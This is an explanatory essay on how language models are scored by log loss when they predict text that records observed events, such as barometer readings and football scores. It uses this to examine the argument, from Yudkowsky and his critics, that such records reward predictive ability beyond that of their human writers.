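# Text that records events its author only observed, and what predicting it demands

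## How a language model is scored on the text it predicts

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting text. Much of that text, such as essays and jokes, came from its writer's own thinking. Other text records outcomes the writer only observed, such as the noon barometer reading in a ship's log, the closing prices and football scores in a newspaper, or the instrument readings in a laboratory notebook. A model that predicts these records well is anticipating events in the world as well as writers' habits. How strongly training pushes a model to do that depends on how training scores its predictions.

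### Tokens and next-token training

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts every document into tokens. The most common method assigns tokens by how often strings occur, so a common word is usually one token and a rare name takes several. This method can split numbers into uneven pieces. *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, whose tokenizer cuts 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630. Changing a single digit can produce an entirely different split. Meta's LLaMA models avoid this by using one token per digit.

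In next-token training, the model receives the beginning of a document and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that did come next, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to give that token a slightly higher probability. It repeats this step at every position in every document, across trillions of tokens.

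The probability of a whole document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Scoring a model token by token is therefore equivalent to scoring it on whole documents. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) states this standard equivalence as a lemma. For the same reason, splitting a number awkwardly into tokens does not distort its score, though it can make the pattern in a column of figures harder to learn. If a model gives 422 a probability of 1/4, then 35 a probability of 1/2, then 630 a probability of 1/8, it has given the full number a probability of 1/64.

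Language models are trained to predict the next token of ordinary text in the initial phase, called pretraining. Developers usually then train the model with other objectives, for instance on human ratings of its answers, and this can change the probabilities it assigns. Gruver's team found that GPT-4's probabilities on time series matched actual frequencies less well than GPT-3's, and they thought this kind of later training was the likely cause.

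Pretraining text stops at a date called the training cutoff. A football result can appear word for word in that text only if it came before the cutoff, so anyone who measures how well a model predicts has to separate text from before and after that date. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, tested public models on web pages from an August 2026 crawl to reduce the overlap with the models' training text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared two DeepMind models, Chinchilla and Gopher, and cautioned that Chinchilla had trained on four times as much data, so some of its lead on language-modelling tests could come from test passages that had leaked into the training text.

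### Log loss, entropy and KL divergence

The penalty for a single prediction is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Write y for that token and q(y) for the model's probability:

log loss = −log₂ q(y)

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A token to which the model assigned a probability of 1/8 adds 3 bits to the total. A token with a probability of 1 adds nothing, and a token with a probability of 0 would make the total infinite. Many papers use natural logarithms instead and report nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and they divide the total by the number of tokens or bytes.

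Part of the loss is unavoidable, because the preceding text rarely settles what comes next. Entropy measures this part. If p(y) is the true probability of each possible outcome, then

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0.

Take a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Its entropy is −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3, or 0.88 bits per toss. A predictor that knows the coin and assigns 70% to heads has exactly this average loss. A predictor that assigns 50% to heads incurs 1 bit on every toss, whichever way the coin lands. The difference of 0.12 bits is the price of using the wrong distribution, and its name is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

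KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y) / q(y)]

The average loss is always the sum of the two, H(p) + KL(p‖q). The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. Four predictors of the same coin compare as follows, in bits:

| Probability assigned to heads | Loss on heads | Loss on tails | Average loss | Excess over entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 70% | 0.51 | 1.74 | 0.88 | 0 |
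| 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 1.10 | 0.22 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 6.64 | 2.00 | 1.12 |

The predictor that gives heads a 90% chance correctly favors heads, but it still scores worse than the one that treats the coin as fair. Log loss penalizes overconfidence heavily, so to score well a model must estimate the probabilities accurately as well as identify the most likely outcome.

The odds of the next token change at every position in a document because the context changes. The average loss over a body of text is therefore the average entropy of the next token given its context, plus the average KL divergence between the true odds and the model's. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) emphasizes that the entropy term is a property of the data, not of the model. Training cannot lower it, but a longer context can, because extra information about earlier text never raises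 the average entropy of the next token.

Suppose a notebook records equal numbers of tosses of two coins and names the coin before each toss. Coin A lands heads 95% of the time and coin B 45%. A predictor that ignores the name and always assigns heads a 70% probability matches the overall rate, and its average loss is 0.88 bits per toss. A predictor that uses the name to assign 95% or 45% has an average loss of 0.64 bits. Both are calibrated, meaning that outcomes occur as often as the probabilities they assign, but the first leaves 0.24 bits of information per toss unused. Ravanbakhsh's team prove the general result that a calibrated model's avoidable loss equals the information about the next token that the context contains and the prediction lacks. In the small models they trained themselves, correcting the calibration removed less than 1% of the estimated avoidable loss, so almost all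 of it came from missing information. In a ship's log, the previous reading, the wind and the season also provide information of this kind.

### Where the lowest loss lies

The predictor with the lowest average loss is the true conditional distribution, the actual probability of each next token given the text before it. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) state this as a proposition in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, and add that any predictor with equally low loss must match this distribution on every context that occurs in the text. For example, after "The food was", a good model spreads its probability over words such as "delicious", "expensive" and "bland". The proof relies only on the fact that KL divergence is zero when two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It makes no assumption about who or what produced the text, and this is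 the starting point for the argument that the writer's ability does not set a ceiling on prediction. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026) applies the same loss and formulas to jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions.

"True" here means true of the text as written. If a ship's clerk rounds every pressure reading to the nearest five, a predictor that expects multiples of five gets the lowest loss. The proposition does not cover contexts that never occur in the text.

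The loss also treats every token alike, whether it belongs to a figure of speech or a barometer reading, so a near miss gets no partial credit. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) notes that cross-entropy (the usual name for average log loss) does not account for distance between tokens. This is convenient for words, because neighbors in a vocabulary can have unrelated meanings, but it looks strange for measurements. Suppose the barometer shows 1013 and that 1013 is a single token. A model that gave 1013 a probability of 1% incurs a loss of 6.6 bits, whether it put most of the remaining probability on 1012 or on 950. Closeness helps only over many readings, because a model that spreads its probability around the likely pressure will, on average, have put more of it on the actual reading.

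Every token counts equally in the average loss, so common kinds of text affect it more than rare ones. Hoffmann's team drew 45% of Chinchilla's training data from a general web collection, 30% from books, 4% from code and 1% from Wikipedia. If barometer readings made up one token in a million, saving one bit on each would lower the average loss by a millionth of a bit. Learning to predict the weather would therefore improve the score, but by far less than learning to predict ordinary prose.

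### What the loss rewards, what a model can represent, what training finds

The proposition about the true conditional distribution describes the best conceivable predictor, and no trained model is that predictor. Hoffmann and colleagues split the loss of an actual model into three parts, for a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is the entropy of the text. The term with N is how far the best possible model of that size falls short of the ideal. The term with D is the further shortfall from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample. Their fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a size term of about 0.08 and a training term of about 0.16. These values apply to the models and data of 2022, and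 E is extrapolated from a fitted curve because nobody can observe the entropy of natural text directly. Ravanbakhsh's team use a range of 0.26 to 0.33 nats per byte (0.38 to 0.48 bits) for their August 2026 web pages. The entropy of logs, prices and scores in particular is a separate question.

The limits on what a model can represent may have little to do with the subject of the text. A typical model condenses the context into a list of d numbers and compares it with a similar list for each token in the vocabulary. Saunshi's team show that when d is smaller than the vocabulary, even the best lists are only guaranteed to match a d-dimensional projection of the true probabilities. The limits can also be looser than one would guess, since a model that predicts numbers digit by digit can express distributions with several peaks or long tails. Each digit narrows the range further, like dividing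 a histogram into finer bins. Gruver's team trained a small model of this kind on only 200 samples from each of several such distributions, and it performed extremely well against standard statistical methods.

Training may find less than a model of a given class could represent. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) draws this distinction in terms of KL divergence, separating the smallest divergence that any model of the class can reach from the error that optimization adds. Repeated training runs give evidence that this added error is real. Ravanbakhsh's team trained character-level models of the same size on the same amount of text, changing only the random seed. At 170 million parameters, a single model had a loss of 0.764 nats per byte, and pooling the predictions of two such models lowered the loss to 0.753. Each run had evidently missed something that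 the other picked up, though both used the same loss function. Pooling cannot reveal errors that all the runs share, so agreement between models is weak evidence that they have found everything there was to find.

The loss also depends only on the probabilities a model outputs. A table of past cases and a physical law that give the same probabilities in every context of the training text have the same training loss, even if they would predict the next storm differently. Showing that some piece of knowledge would lower the loss therefore doesn't show that a model can hold that knowledge or will learn it in training.

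For authored prose, the true conditional distribution describes what the writer knows, intends and tends to say. The noon entry in a ship's log depends only partly on the writer, because the clerk's habits determined the wording and layout but the weather determined the figure. What does log loss reward in a predictor when the world, rather than the writer, determined the next token?

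## What makes a piece of text a record

A ship's log may hold a barometer reading and the captain's forecast for the night on the same line. If the air pressure had been lower, the captain would have written a lower figure. A less experienced captain would have written the same figure but perhaps a less accurate forecast. The reading and the forecast have different causes, so a predictor needs different knowledge for each.

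A text, or part of one, is a record if its content depended on something in the world that the writer observed and did not compute. It is authored if the writer's own thinking or choice determined the content. In most cases, a substitution test can separate the two by checking whether a less able observer, with the same view of the same events, would have written the same content. A cabin boy can read 1013 off the barometer as well as the captain can, so the figure is a record, but he could not have supplied the captain's opinion, so the opinion is authored.

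An observer substituted for the author has to be able to make the observation, and some observations take a lot of skill. A radiologist's note of a hairline fracture depends on the bone, but a first-year student might have written "normal" for the same image. Whether such a note counts as a record is a matter of degree, because its content depends on both the world and the observer's training.

Whether a sentence is a record depends on what caused it to be written, which the wording alone may not show. Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, searched for events in Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens of training text. They counted anything that happens at a particular time and left out hypothetical, negated and future events. That definition covers most sentences in a match report, but also a murder in a novel,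 and Dolma includes books.

### Outcome and wording

A report contains some surprise about what happened and some about how the writer put it. The chain rule of information theory separates them:

H(outcome, wording) = H(outcome) + H(wording | outcome)

The first term is the average surprise of the outcome, and a predictor needs a model of the world to approach it. The second is the average surprise of the words to a reader who already knows the outcome, which requires a model of the writer. Log loss splits the same way for each report, because the two probabilities multiply. The equality holds because log loss treats every wording as distinct. *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication* (2024) instead groups synonymous wordings under one meaning, and the equality becomes an inequality.

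Take an invented football report with the score "2–1". Suppose that the home team, Rovers, score 1.5 goals on average in a match like this one and the visitors, Town, score 1.1. If goals come independently and at a steady rate, each team's total follows a Poisson distribution, in which a team with mean μ scores k goals with probability e^(−μ) μ^k / k!. Then

P(2–1) = (e^(−1.5) × 1.5² / 2) × (e^(−1.1) × 1.1) = 0.251 × 0.366 = 0.092

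Encoding the score with the Poisson predictor takes 3.4 bits. A predictor based only on the fact that football scores are low, which spreads its probability evenly over 0 to 5 goals for each team, needs 5.2 bits because it covers 36 possible scores. The Poisson predictor would not do as well on every match, and would average 4.2 bits if its assumptions were exactly right.

The assumptions are roughly right. Nolan, Barreto-Souza and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian bivariate conditional Poisson regression for goal dependence*, describe independent Poisson goals as a standard starting point for modeling football and trace the approach to a 1982 model. They report averages of 1.57 home goals and 1.25 away goals for the 2018–19 Premier League season, and with those averages the probability of 2–1 is also 0.092. Independence is more doubtful. *On the dependence in football match outcomes* (2021)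 found that several scorelines occur at rates significantly different from what independence implies. Shelopugin and Sirotkin (2026), in *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide*, use a correction for low-scoring draws, which the independent model underestimates. With their fitted value, the correction would make 0–0 about 10% more likely in the Rovers match and 1–1 about 6% more likely, and leave the probability of 2–1 unchanged.

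Researchers disagree about whether the two teams' scores in a football match are positively or negatively correlated. *Bayesian weighted discrete-time dynamic models for association football prediction* (2025) describes a positive correlation as widely recognized, while Nolan's team found a negative one in 1,140 Premier League matches. A predictor that got the sign right would lower its loss on scores by learning about football, without learning anything about sportswriters.

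The sportswriter chooses the verb, so "Rovers beat Town" and "Rovers edged past Town" can report the same result. If this reporter writes "edged past" for a quarter of one-goal home wins, the phrase adds 2 bits of information once the score is known. A better estimate of how often Rovers win would not reduce that number, but familiarity with the reporter's earlier columns might. The predictor still needs the score to predict the wording, since hardly anyone writes "edged past" after a 5–0 win.

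### Hard cases

A chess scoresheet kept by someone who cannot play is a record. The scribe has to know the notation and watch the board, and a grandmaster recording the same game would have written the same moves. The two players chose those moves by searching for good ones, so the process behind a record can include thought, as long as the writer did not do it.

A stenographer who knows no physics can transcribe a physics lecture word for word. The transcript is a record relative to the stenographer, even though the lecturer authored the words. To predict it, a model needs whatever it would need to predict the lecturer's own manuscript, plus some allowance for mishearing. Knowing that a text is a record therefore isn't enough to determine how hard it is to predict, or whether predicting it takes knowledge of nature or of people.

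The same text, "14 degrees, rain", can be a weather forecast or a weather reading. The forecast is authored, however well it correlates with the weather, because a less able forecaster would have written a different one. If the forecaster habitually expects too much rain, a predictor has to reproduce that bias to predict the forecasts as well as possible, but not to predict the readings.

A diary of one's own acts is harder to classify. "Walked to the mill, got soaked" reports a choice that the diarist made that morning, and the diarist's character helps to explain both the walk and the sentence. But the walk is over by evening, so thinking more clearly at the desk would not change where the diarist went, and a dull companion on the same road could have written the same entry. The entry is a record of a process that happens to include its writer. "Tomorrow I shall walk to the mill", by contrast,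 is authored. The substitution test gives no clear result for "felt ashamed all evening", because nobody else could have had the same view of the feeling.

Lists of computed values pass the substitution test but are not records. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023), an essay on how hard internet text is to predict, discusses the results sections of papers and news stories alongside lists of hashes with their plaintexts. A hash is a fixed-length string that a program computes from an input, the plaintext, by a method that is easy to run forward and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. Anyone who ran the same program on the same plaintexts would have produced the same list, whatever their ability. But the hashes don't depend on any observed event that could have turned out differently, because the plaintexts determine them mathematically. The same is true of Yudkowsky's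 list of products of two primes followed by the primes. These lists show that a text can be much harder to predict than to write, but the results sections and news stories are needed to show that predicting text teaches a model about the world.

A fabricated lab notebook may look exactly like a genuine one. But the forger made up its numbers, and they would have been the same whatever an experiment had shown, so the notebook is authored text rather than a record. A model that predicts it well has learned how people invent data.

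Thousands of books give 15 April 1912 as the date the *Titanic* sank. Almost none of their writers saw it happen. The date in their books is a second-hand record, copied from earlier accounts that trace back to people who were there, and a less skilled historian would have copied the same date. A model trained on many copies of the date can predict it from memory, so a text can be a record even when predicting it requires no understanding of ships or ice.

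### The layers between an event and the page

Between the air pressure and the entry in the log stand a dial, a rule for rounding and a clerk. A predictor of records may have to model each of them:

| Layer | Barometer entry | Football score |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Air pressure at noon | The teams' play |
| Instrument | A dial that reads two units too high | A referee who allows or disallows goals |
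| Recording convention | Rounding to the nearest five | Whether extra time counts |
| Writer | Phrasing, slips of the pen | "Beat" or "edged past" |

The probability of the text combines them all:

P(text) = Σ P(outcome) × P(reading | outcome) × P(entry | reading) × P(wording | entry)

The sum runs over every outcome, reading and entry that could have led to the text. In the earlier split, "outcome" meant the outcome as recorded, so its entropy covers the first three layers together.

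A record depends on the instrument's errors and the recorder's habits as well as on the process being recorded, so expertise in the process is not enough to predict it. Suppose the true pressure at noon is 1011. The dial reads two units too high and shows 1013, which the clerk rounds to the nearest five and writes as 1015. A perfect meteorologist who knew about the rounding but not about the dial's error would wrongly predict 1010.

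Football has the same complication. In Shelopugin and Sirotkin's data, the score of a match includes extra time but not penalty shootouts, and they removed forfeited matches. But they test their predictions against the result after 90 minutes. If Rovers and Town are level at 1–1 after 90 minutes and Rovers score once in extra time, the same match is recorded as 2–1 under the first convention and 1–1 under the second. They found an average of 1.02 goals in extra time, compared with 2.69 in an average match, so a predictor that uses the wrong convention will misestimate the number of goals in cup ties.

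In the process layer, scoring rates change with the score and may also depend on the crowd. Shelopugin and Sirotkin estimate that when a team takes a one-goal lead, its scoring rate falls and its opponent's rises, and that the effect reverses at a three-goal lead. In the 2020–21 Premier League season, when the pandemic kept most spectators out, Nolan and colleagues counted 1.35 home goals and 1.34 away goals per match. With the 2018–19 averages, the Poisson formula gives a 2–1 home win a probability of 0.092 and a 2–1 away win 0.073. With the 2020–21 averages, the probabilities are 0.083 and 0.082. Nolan and colleagues caution that the raw difference between seasons does not prove that the crowd caused it. Even so, a predictor that gave the two teams more equal odds when the stadium was empty would have done better that season.

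Predicting authored text means inferring hidden causes in the writer's head, while predicting a record also means inferring the events the writer observed. Suppose a clerk reads a pressure dial and writes down the value. A predictor with a perfect copy of the clerk's mind from just before the reading could predict the phrasing and handwriting, but it could predict the pressure only as well as the clerk could have guessed it.

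In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) discuss an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, in which a murder mystery finally names the culprit. A model that can predict the name must have worked it out from the evidence. They point out that the novelist may instead have picked the murderer first and written the story around that choice. The reader's task is harder than the writer's, but the writer knew the answer from the start. A newspaper reporter covering a real trial, by contrast, learns the verdict only when the jury delivers it.

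### When the outcome comes first

Reporters usually write after the event is over, so they can put the outcome anywhere in the text, and in news they tend to put it at the top. For *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), annotators picked out the most important sentences in 100 news articles, and nearly 60% of the important information was in the first third. Stories also present events out of order. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) wrote and annotated 360 narratives. In 23.9% of the event pairs with a clear before and after, the later event came first in the text. They chose the passages themselves and included some with deliberate flashbacks, so that share is not an estimate for the web as a whole.

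The order of a text affects what it takes to predict a token. A model can get the score of a match by counting if the report describes all three goals first. If the report opens with the score, the model needs the Poisson calculation or something better to predict it, but the descriptions of the goals become easier to predict because the score gives the number of goals.

A perfect predictor needs the same total number of bits whether the score or the description comes first. Suppose the reporter uses "edged past" only for one-goal home wins, and for a quarter of those. If the Rovers report gives the 2–1 score first, the score takes 3.4 bits and the phrase another 2, for a total of 5.4. If the report instead begins "Rovers edged past Town", the phrase takes 4.1 bits, because one-goal home wins make up 23% of matches under the Poisson assumptions and the phrase therefore has a probability of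 5.8%. The phrase raises the probability of 2–1 from 9% to 40%, so the score then takes only 1.3 bits. The total is again 5.4, but the predictor has used much of its football knowledge to predict a verb.

Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, illustrate the point with the 81 products of two digits from 1 to 9, written like 3 × 4 = 12. In forward order, each factor has a probability of 1/9, and the answer is then certain. In backward order, the final 2 has a probability of 12/81, the 1 before it 4/12, and the second factor, 4, has a probability of 1/4, after which the 3 is certain. The probabilities multiply to 1/81, or 6.3 bits, in both directions.

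Trained models come close to this symmetry on ordinary text but don't quite reach it. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained identical models on normal and reversed text, and the backward model's loss was 0.76% higher in English and 2.65% higher in French. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) also found higher loss for models trained on reversed neuroscience papers, though these models did about as well as forward models on BrainBench, a neuroscience test. Reversing the order of all the tokens is a cruder change than putting the result before its causes, so these figures are at best a rough guide to how much outcome-first reporting raises a model's loss.

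The symmetry can also fail badly, and hash lists are the extreme case. Suppose each plaintext is 64 random bits and each hash is 256 bits. If the plaintext comes first, a model that can run the hash program has a loss of 64 bits on the plaintext and zero on the hash. If the hash comes first, a predictor with unlimited computing power could still keep the total loss to 64 bits by trying every possible plaintext, but a realistic one would have a loss of 256 bits on the hash and nearly 64 more on the plaintext. Finzi and colleagues prove that such a gap exists for any predictor with realistic limits on its running time, if suitable one-way functions exist, as cryptographers generally assume.

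They also looked for a milder version in chess. They trained models on the same games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the position first. Working out the position only requires tracking the moves, while working out the moves from the position requires reconstructing how the game got there. At larger training budgets, models trained on the position-first format had a higher loss but, by the team's measure, also learned more structure. The result carries over to news and accident reports only by analogy, because an observed outcome rarely follows from its causes as strictly as a chess position follows from the moves.

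In a reply to Yudkowsky's essay, the commenter Tom Shlomi argues that a model trained to predict each step of a process from the steps before it cannot outdo the process, but that texts often give outcomes first. By this argument, a good enough predictor trained on games whose headers name the winner could play better than any human in the data when given a header in which White wins. But the header doesn't guarantee play that strong. It multiplies the probability of each White move by how often White goes on to win after it, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If players choose a strong move 10% of the time, and win 60% of games after it but 50% after other moves, the header raises the strong move's probability only to about 12%. The model would predict how people play in the games they win, including games they win because the opponent blundered.

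## The argument that records reward more ability than their writers had

Yudkowsky wrote his April 2023 essay to rebut the common assumption that a language model trained on human writing cannot become more capable than the humans who wrote it. Finzi and colleagues describe a more general view as prevalent, that a model can at best match the process that generated its data and so should not learn anything the process lacks. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of all the text on the internet, and then asks whether the difficulty of that task stops at the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of it.

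One of Yudkowsky's arguments is that predicting records can reward more ability than their writers had. The results section of a paper reports what an experiment showed. A news story reports what happened on a particular day, and perhaps no human was smart enough to foresee it. The reporter didn't have to foresee it, because reporters write afterwards. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page on the website of a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a medical example. A doctor's note describes a confused, trembling patient and then gives the ammonia result, which could be "elevated" or "normal". The doctor only has to copy the result, but a model predicting that word has to estimate how much ammonia was in the patient's blood.

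Yudkowsky credits a short version of the idea to Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist: text is a shadow of causal processes, and learning to predict the text means learning to predict those processes. He gives no source for the remark, but Sutskever said similar things at about that time. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) reports that he told Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, that a network trained on text learns a representation of the process that produced the text, "a projection of the world".

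In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever added that predicting a token well means understanding the reality that led to it. His main argument, though, suggested that a model could learn from ordinary people's writing how they think, and then extrapolate to a person with far more insight than anyone who exists. This argument concerns authored text, and it requires models to generalize well beyond their data. In a 2025 interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, he called it fundamental that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The argument from records doesn't depend on extrapolating to such a person, because the outcomes are already in the training text.

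### The premises

Yudkowsky's essay is a series of examples rather than a proof. For records, the reasoning behind them has three premises:

1. Training lowers a model's average log loss on all of its training text, including records.
2. Some records report outcomes that no human could have predicted from the text before them.
3. A model that predicts those outcomes better has a lower log loss.

The conclusion is that the loss sets no ceiling at the writers' ability. To conclude that models will *acquire* abilities their writers lacked, one needs at least three more:

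4. A model of practical size can represent the ability and apply it with the computation available for each token.
5. Training will find the ability, rather than spend the model's capacity on other text.
6. What training finds works on new cases and is not just a memory of old ones.

Premise 1 is true of pretraining, but developers now train models further after that stage. A 2024 reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay considered the question academic by then, because developers were also training models on synthetic data and human feedback. The argument's logic is unaffected, but a current chatbot that outperforms experts is weak evidence about the effect of training on records, since its ability may have come from a later stage.

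### Unpredictable for people, or for anyone

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied to the essay with the example of lottery numbers. Some people try to predict the winning numbers because success would pay so well, but nobody can, and the size of the prize reveals very little about the people who try. Kulveit argued that what a loss function "would like" a system to do is weak evidence of what the system will do.

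The lottery also shows that premise 2 is too broad. No human could have predicted a newspaper's list of winning numbers, but no model could do better than chance on it either. A person who knows the odds already achieves the lowest possible loss on the list, so the list rewards no ability beyond that. Yudkowsky's news stories raise the same problem, because an event that surprised everyone may have been close to random rather than beyond human intelligence to predict. Premise 2 should therefore be narrowed to the claim that some records report outcomes that people predict less well than the preceding text allows.

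*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, an earlier post that makes much the same argument, uses chess engines as an example. It supposes that the internet contains many games between copies of Stockfish, a program that plays far better than any human. A person typed the games in, but that person's skill at chess doesn't affect the moves. Even a grandmaster would fail to predict many of them, while another copy of Stockfish with the same settings could predict most. A model that played at Stockfish's level could therefore predict the games better than people can, and would have a lower loss. The post suggests thinking of internet text as written by the whole universe, with humans as the part that touches the keyboard.

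A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, titotal, proposed the opposite case, in which a future model is trained on every human chess game except those involving an engine. titotal argued that the model might need a brilliant understanding of chess to predict Magnus Carlsen's next move, but it would be learning how humans play, and Stockfish would easily beat it. titotal is right about what the loss rewards when the moves are in their normal order. A predictor that put all its probability on the strongest move would do badly whenever a player missed it.

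Such a model might still play somewhat better than the people in its data. A commenter on the earlier post mentions the Maia chess programs, each trained on human games at a fixed rating. As far as the commenter knew, the weaker ones play well above that rating, probably because always choosing the most likely move avoids individual players' random blunders. The extra strength would then come from how the program uses its predictions, since the loss is lowest when the model gives blunders their true probability.

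Predicting text thus doesn't always reward superhuman ability, because that depends on what produced the recorded outcomes. Stockfish is an unusually convenient case because anyone can run a second copy to see how predictable its moves are, which is impossible with a patient or a war. In medical and war records, people plausibly miss useful clues in the preceding text, but somebody has to measure how much they miss.

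### Why the reward continues past human level

Premise 3 follows from the definition of log loss, but the details of training show why the writer's ability drops out. A model computes a score z for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores to probabilities: the probability q of a token is e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all tokens. Measured in nats, the slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is q − 1 if that token comes next, and q if it does not. Suppose the token comes next in a fraction p of the cases with this context. The average slope is then

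p(q − 1) + (1 − p)q = q − p

Training adjusts each token's score in the direction that reduces the loss, so the average adjustment is zero only when the model's probability for the token matches its actual frequency. The formula does not include what a human would have guessed.

In the ammonia example, the model gives "elevated" a probability of 70% and "normal" 20%, and the next word is "normal". The loss is 2.3 bits, and the update makes "normal" slightly more likely in similar cases. *If Anyone Builds It* presents this as a small correction to the model's understanding of medicine. A single case can't show that 70% was wrong, though. If 70% of such patients do have elevated ammonia, the updates will cancel out and the model's prediction will stay at 70%.

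Now suppose the notes contain a pattern no doctor has noticed, which divides these patients into two equal groups. In one group 95% have elevated ammonia, and in the other 45% do. A model that gives everyone 70% predicts as well as the best doctor. As with the two coins in the notebook, a model that uses the pattern saves a further 0.24 bits per patient, ignoring the other possible words. The updates no longer cancel within each group, so training keeps pushing the model toward using the pattern even after it matches the doctors.

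Another comment on Yudkowsky's essay puts this in terms of the loss gradient, the direction in which training pushes a model. The commenter thought Kulveit had focused too much on the minimum of the loss, which no real system reaches. The argument only needs the gradient to point toward better predictions for a model already at human level. Kulveit answered that he had disputed only a particular step in the essay, not this broad claim.

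Yudkowsky also contrasts prediction with a weaker kind of imitation. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network produces examples and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. A GAN that produced results sections could invent any plausible experiment and result, while a predictor's score depends on the result a particular experiment had. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, doubted the comparison in his comments on the essay. He noted that a GAN can also be required to complete a given text in a way that looks human, which he considered even harder than next-token prediction. The contrast holds for text invented from scratch, but it doesn't show that imitation is always easier.

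### From reward to ability

Premises 4 to 6 are about real models, which have limited size, data and computing time. Kulveit describes their problem as cognitive economy, meaning how to use limited resources to reduce prediction error as much as possible. If the start of a text shows that a list of random numbers follows, a smart predictor will not devote much of its limited resources to reconstructing how somebody generated them.

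The same trade-off applies to records that are predictable in principle. Rare tokens barely affect the average loss, so if the hidden ammonia pattern and a common turn of phrase took the same capacity to learn, a small model would probably reduce its loss more by learning the phrase. This is a reason to doubt that a model of a given size would have the ability. A larger model could have room for both, so the writers' ability still doesn't limit the model's.

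An experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows both sides of this argument on a small scale. They used Rule 30, a simple program that updates a row of zeros and ones, setting each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbors. The researchers hid some of the input bits from a language model and trained it to predict the output. The program has all the bits and only applies the rule, while the model must also infer the missing bits. The computation this requires grows exponentially with the number of hidden bits, since 3 bits have 8 possible combinations and 20 have about a million. The model learned more structure, by the team's measure, when the number of hidden bits was small but not zero. So a predictor can acquire more than the generating process uses, but in this case only while the inference was feasible. Rule 30 is also much more orderly than a hospital, and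 the experiment doesn't show how often natural records fall within the feasible range.

Christiano used a game to make the point about difficulty. In his version of rock-paper-scissors, each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a standard encryption method. (The encryption has to include random padding, or a player could encrypt all three moves and see which one matches.) Playing perfectly requires breaking RSA, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But winning a third of the games only requires playing at random. The log loss for predicting the opponent's move is 1.58 bits without breaking the encryption and zero with it. That entire improvement is available from the beginning of training, but a program could train forever without achieving any of it.

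Christiano concluded that one can infer little about GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when he was writing, from the difficulty of perfect text prediction, because GPT-4's predictions were far from perfect. He thought that reaching GPT-4's loss on text was probably much easier than matching humans at what they do. But like Yudkowsky, he expected text predictors to become much smarter than humans in the limit.

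Kulveit objected most strongly to the essay's claim that GPT's training task is harder than being a human. Human brains also predict their sensory input, he argued, and doing that perfectly would require understanding everything in the observable universe that can be understood. Physicists who looked for the Higgs boson had to predict the combined results of huge numbers of particle collisions, so the difficulty of human tasks isn't capped at an ordinary human level either. To compare difficulty, one has to specify how well each task must be done. GPT-4 predicts text better than humans can, but it could not do what humans do. Kulveit's phone can store a random 50,000-digit number that he cannot memorize, but that doesn't make the phone smarter than him.

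Yudkowsky replied that he had been arguing against a narrower argument, that AIs trained to imitate human text have no use for abilities humans lack. He meant that being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task, and he agreed that comparing the two tasks at perfect performance would be a mistake. Kulveit accepted the conclusion about the ceiling but still did not think the essay's reasoning supported it. Neither of them defended premises 4 to 6, which Yudkowsky's narrower claim doesn't need.

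### Direct prediction and prediction through human reasoning

Christiano also asked how a model might correctly predict the outcome of a news story, which can't be determined from the loss function. The model may have learned from many earlier stories how such events tend to go, and use that to predict what the reporter will write. Or it may have learned from analysts' writing how a person would think through the situation, and reproduce those steps to reach an answer. In the second case, the steps work for the model for the same reason they work for people.

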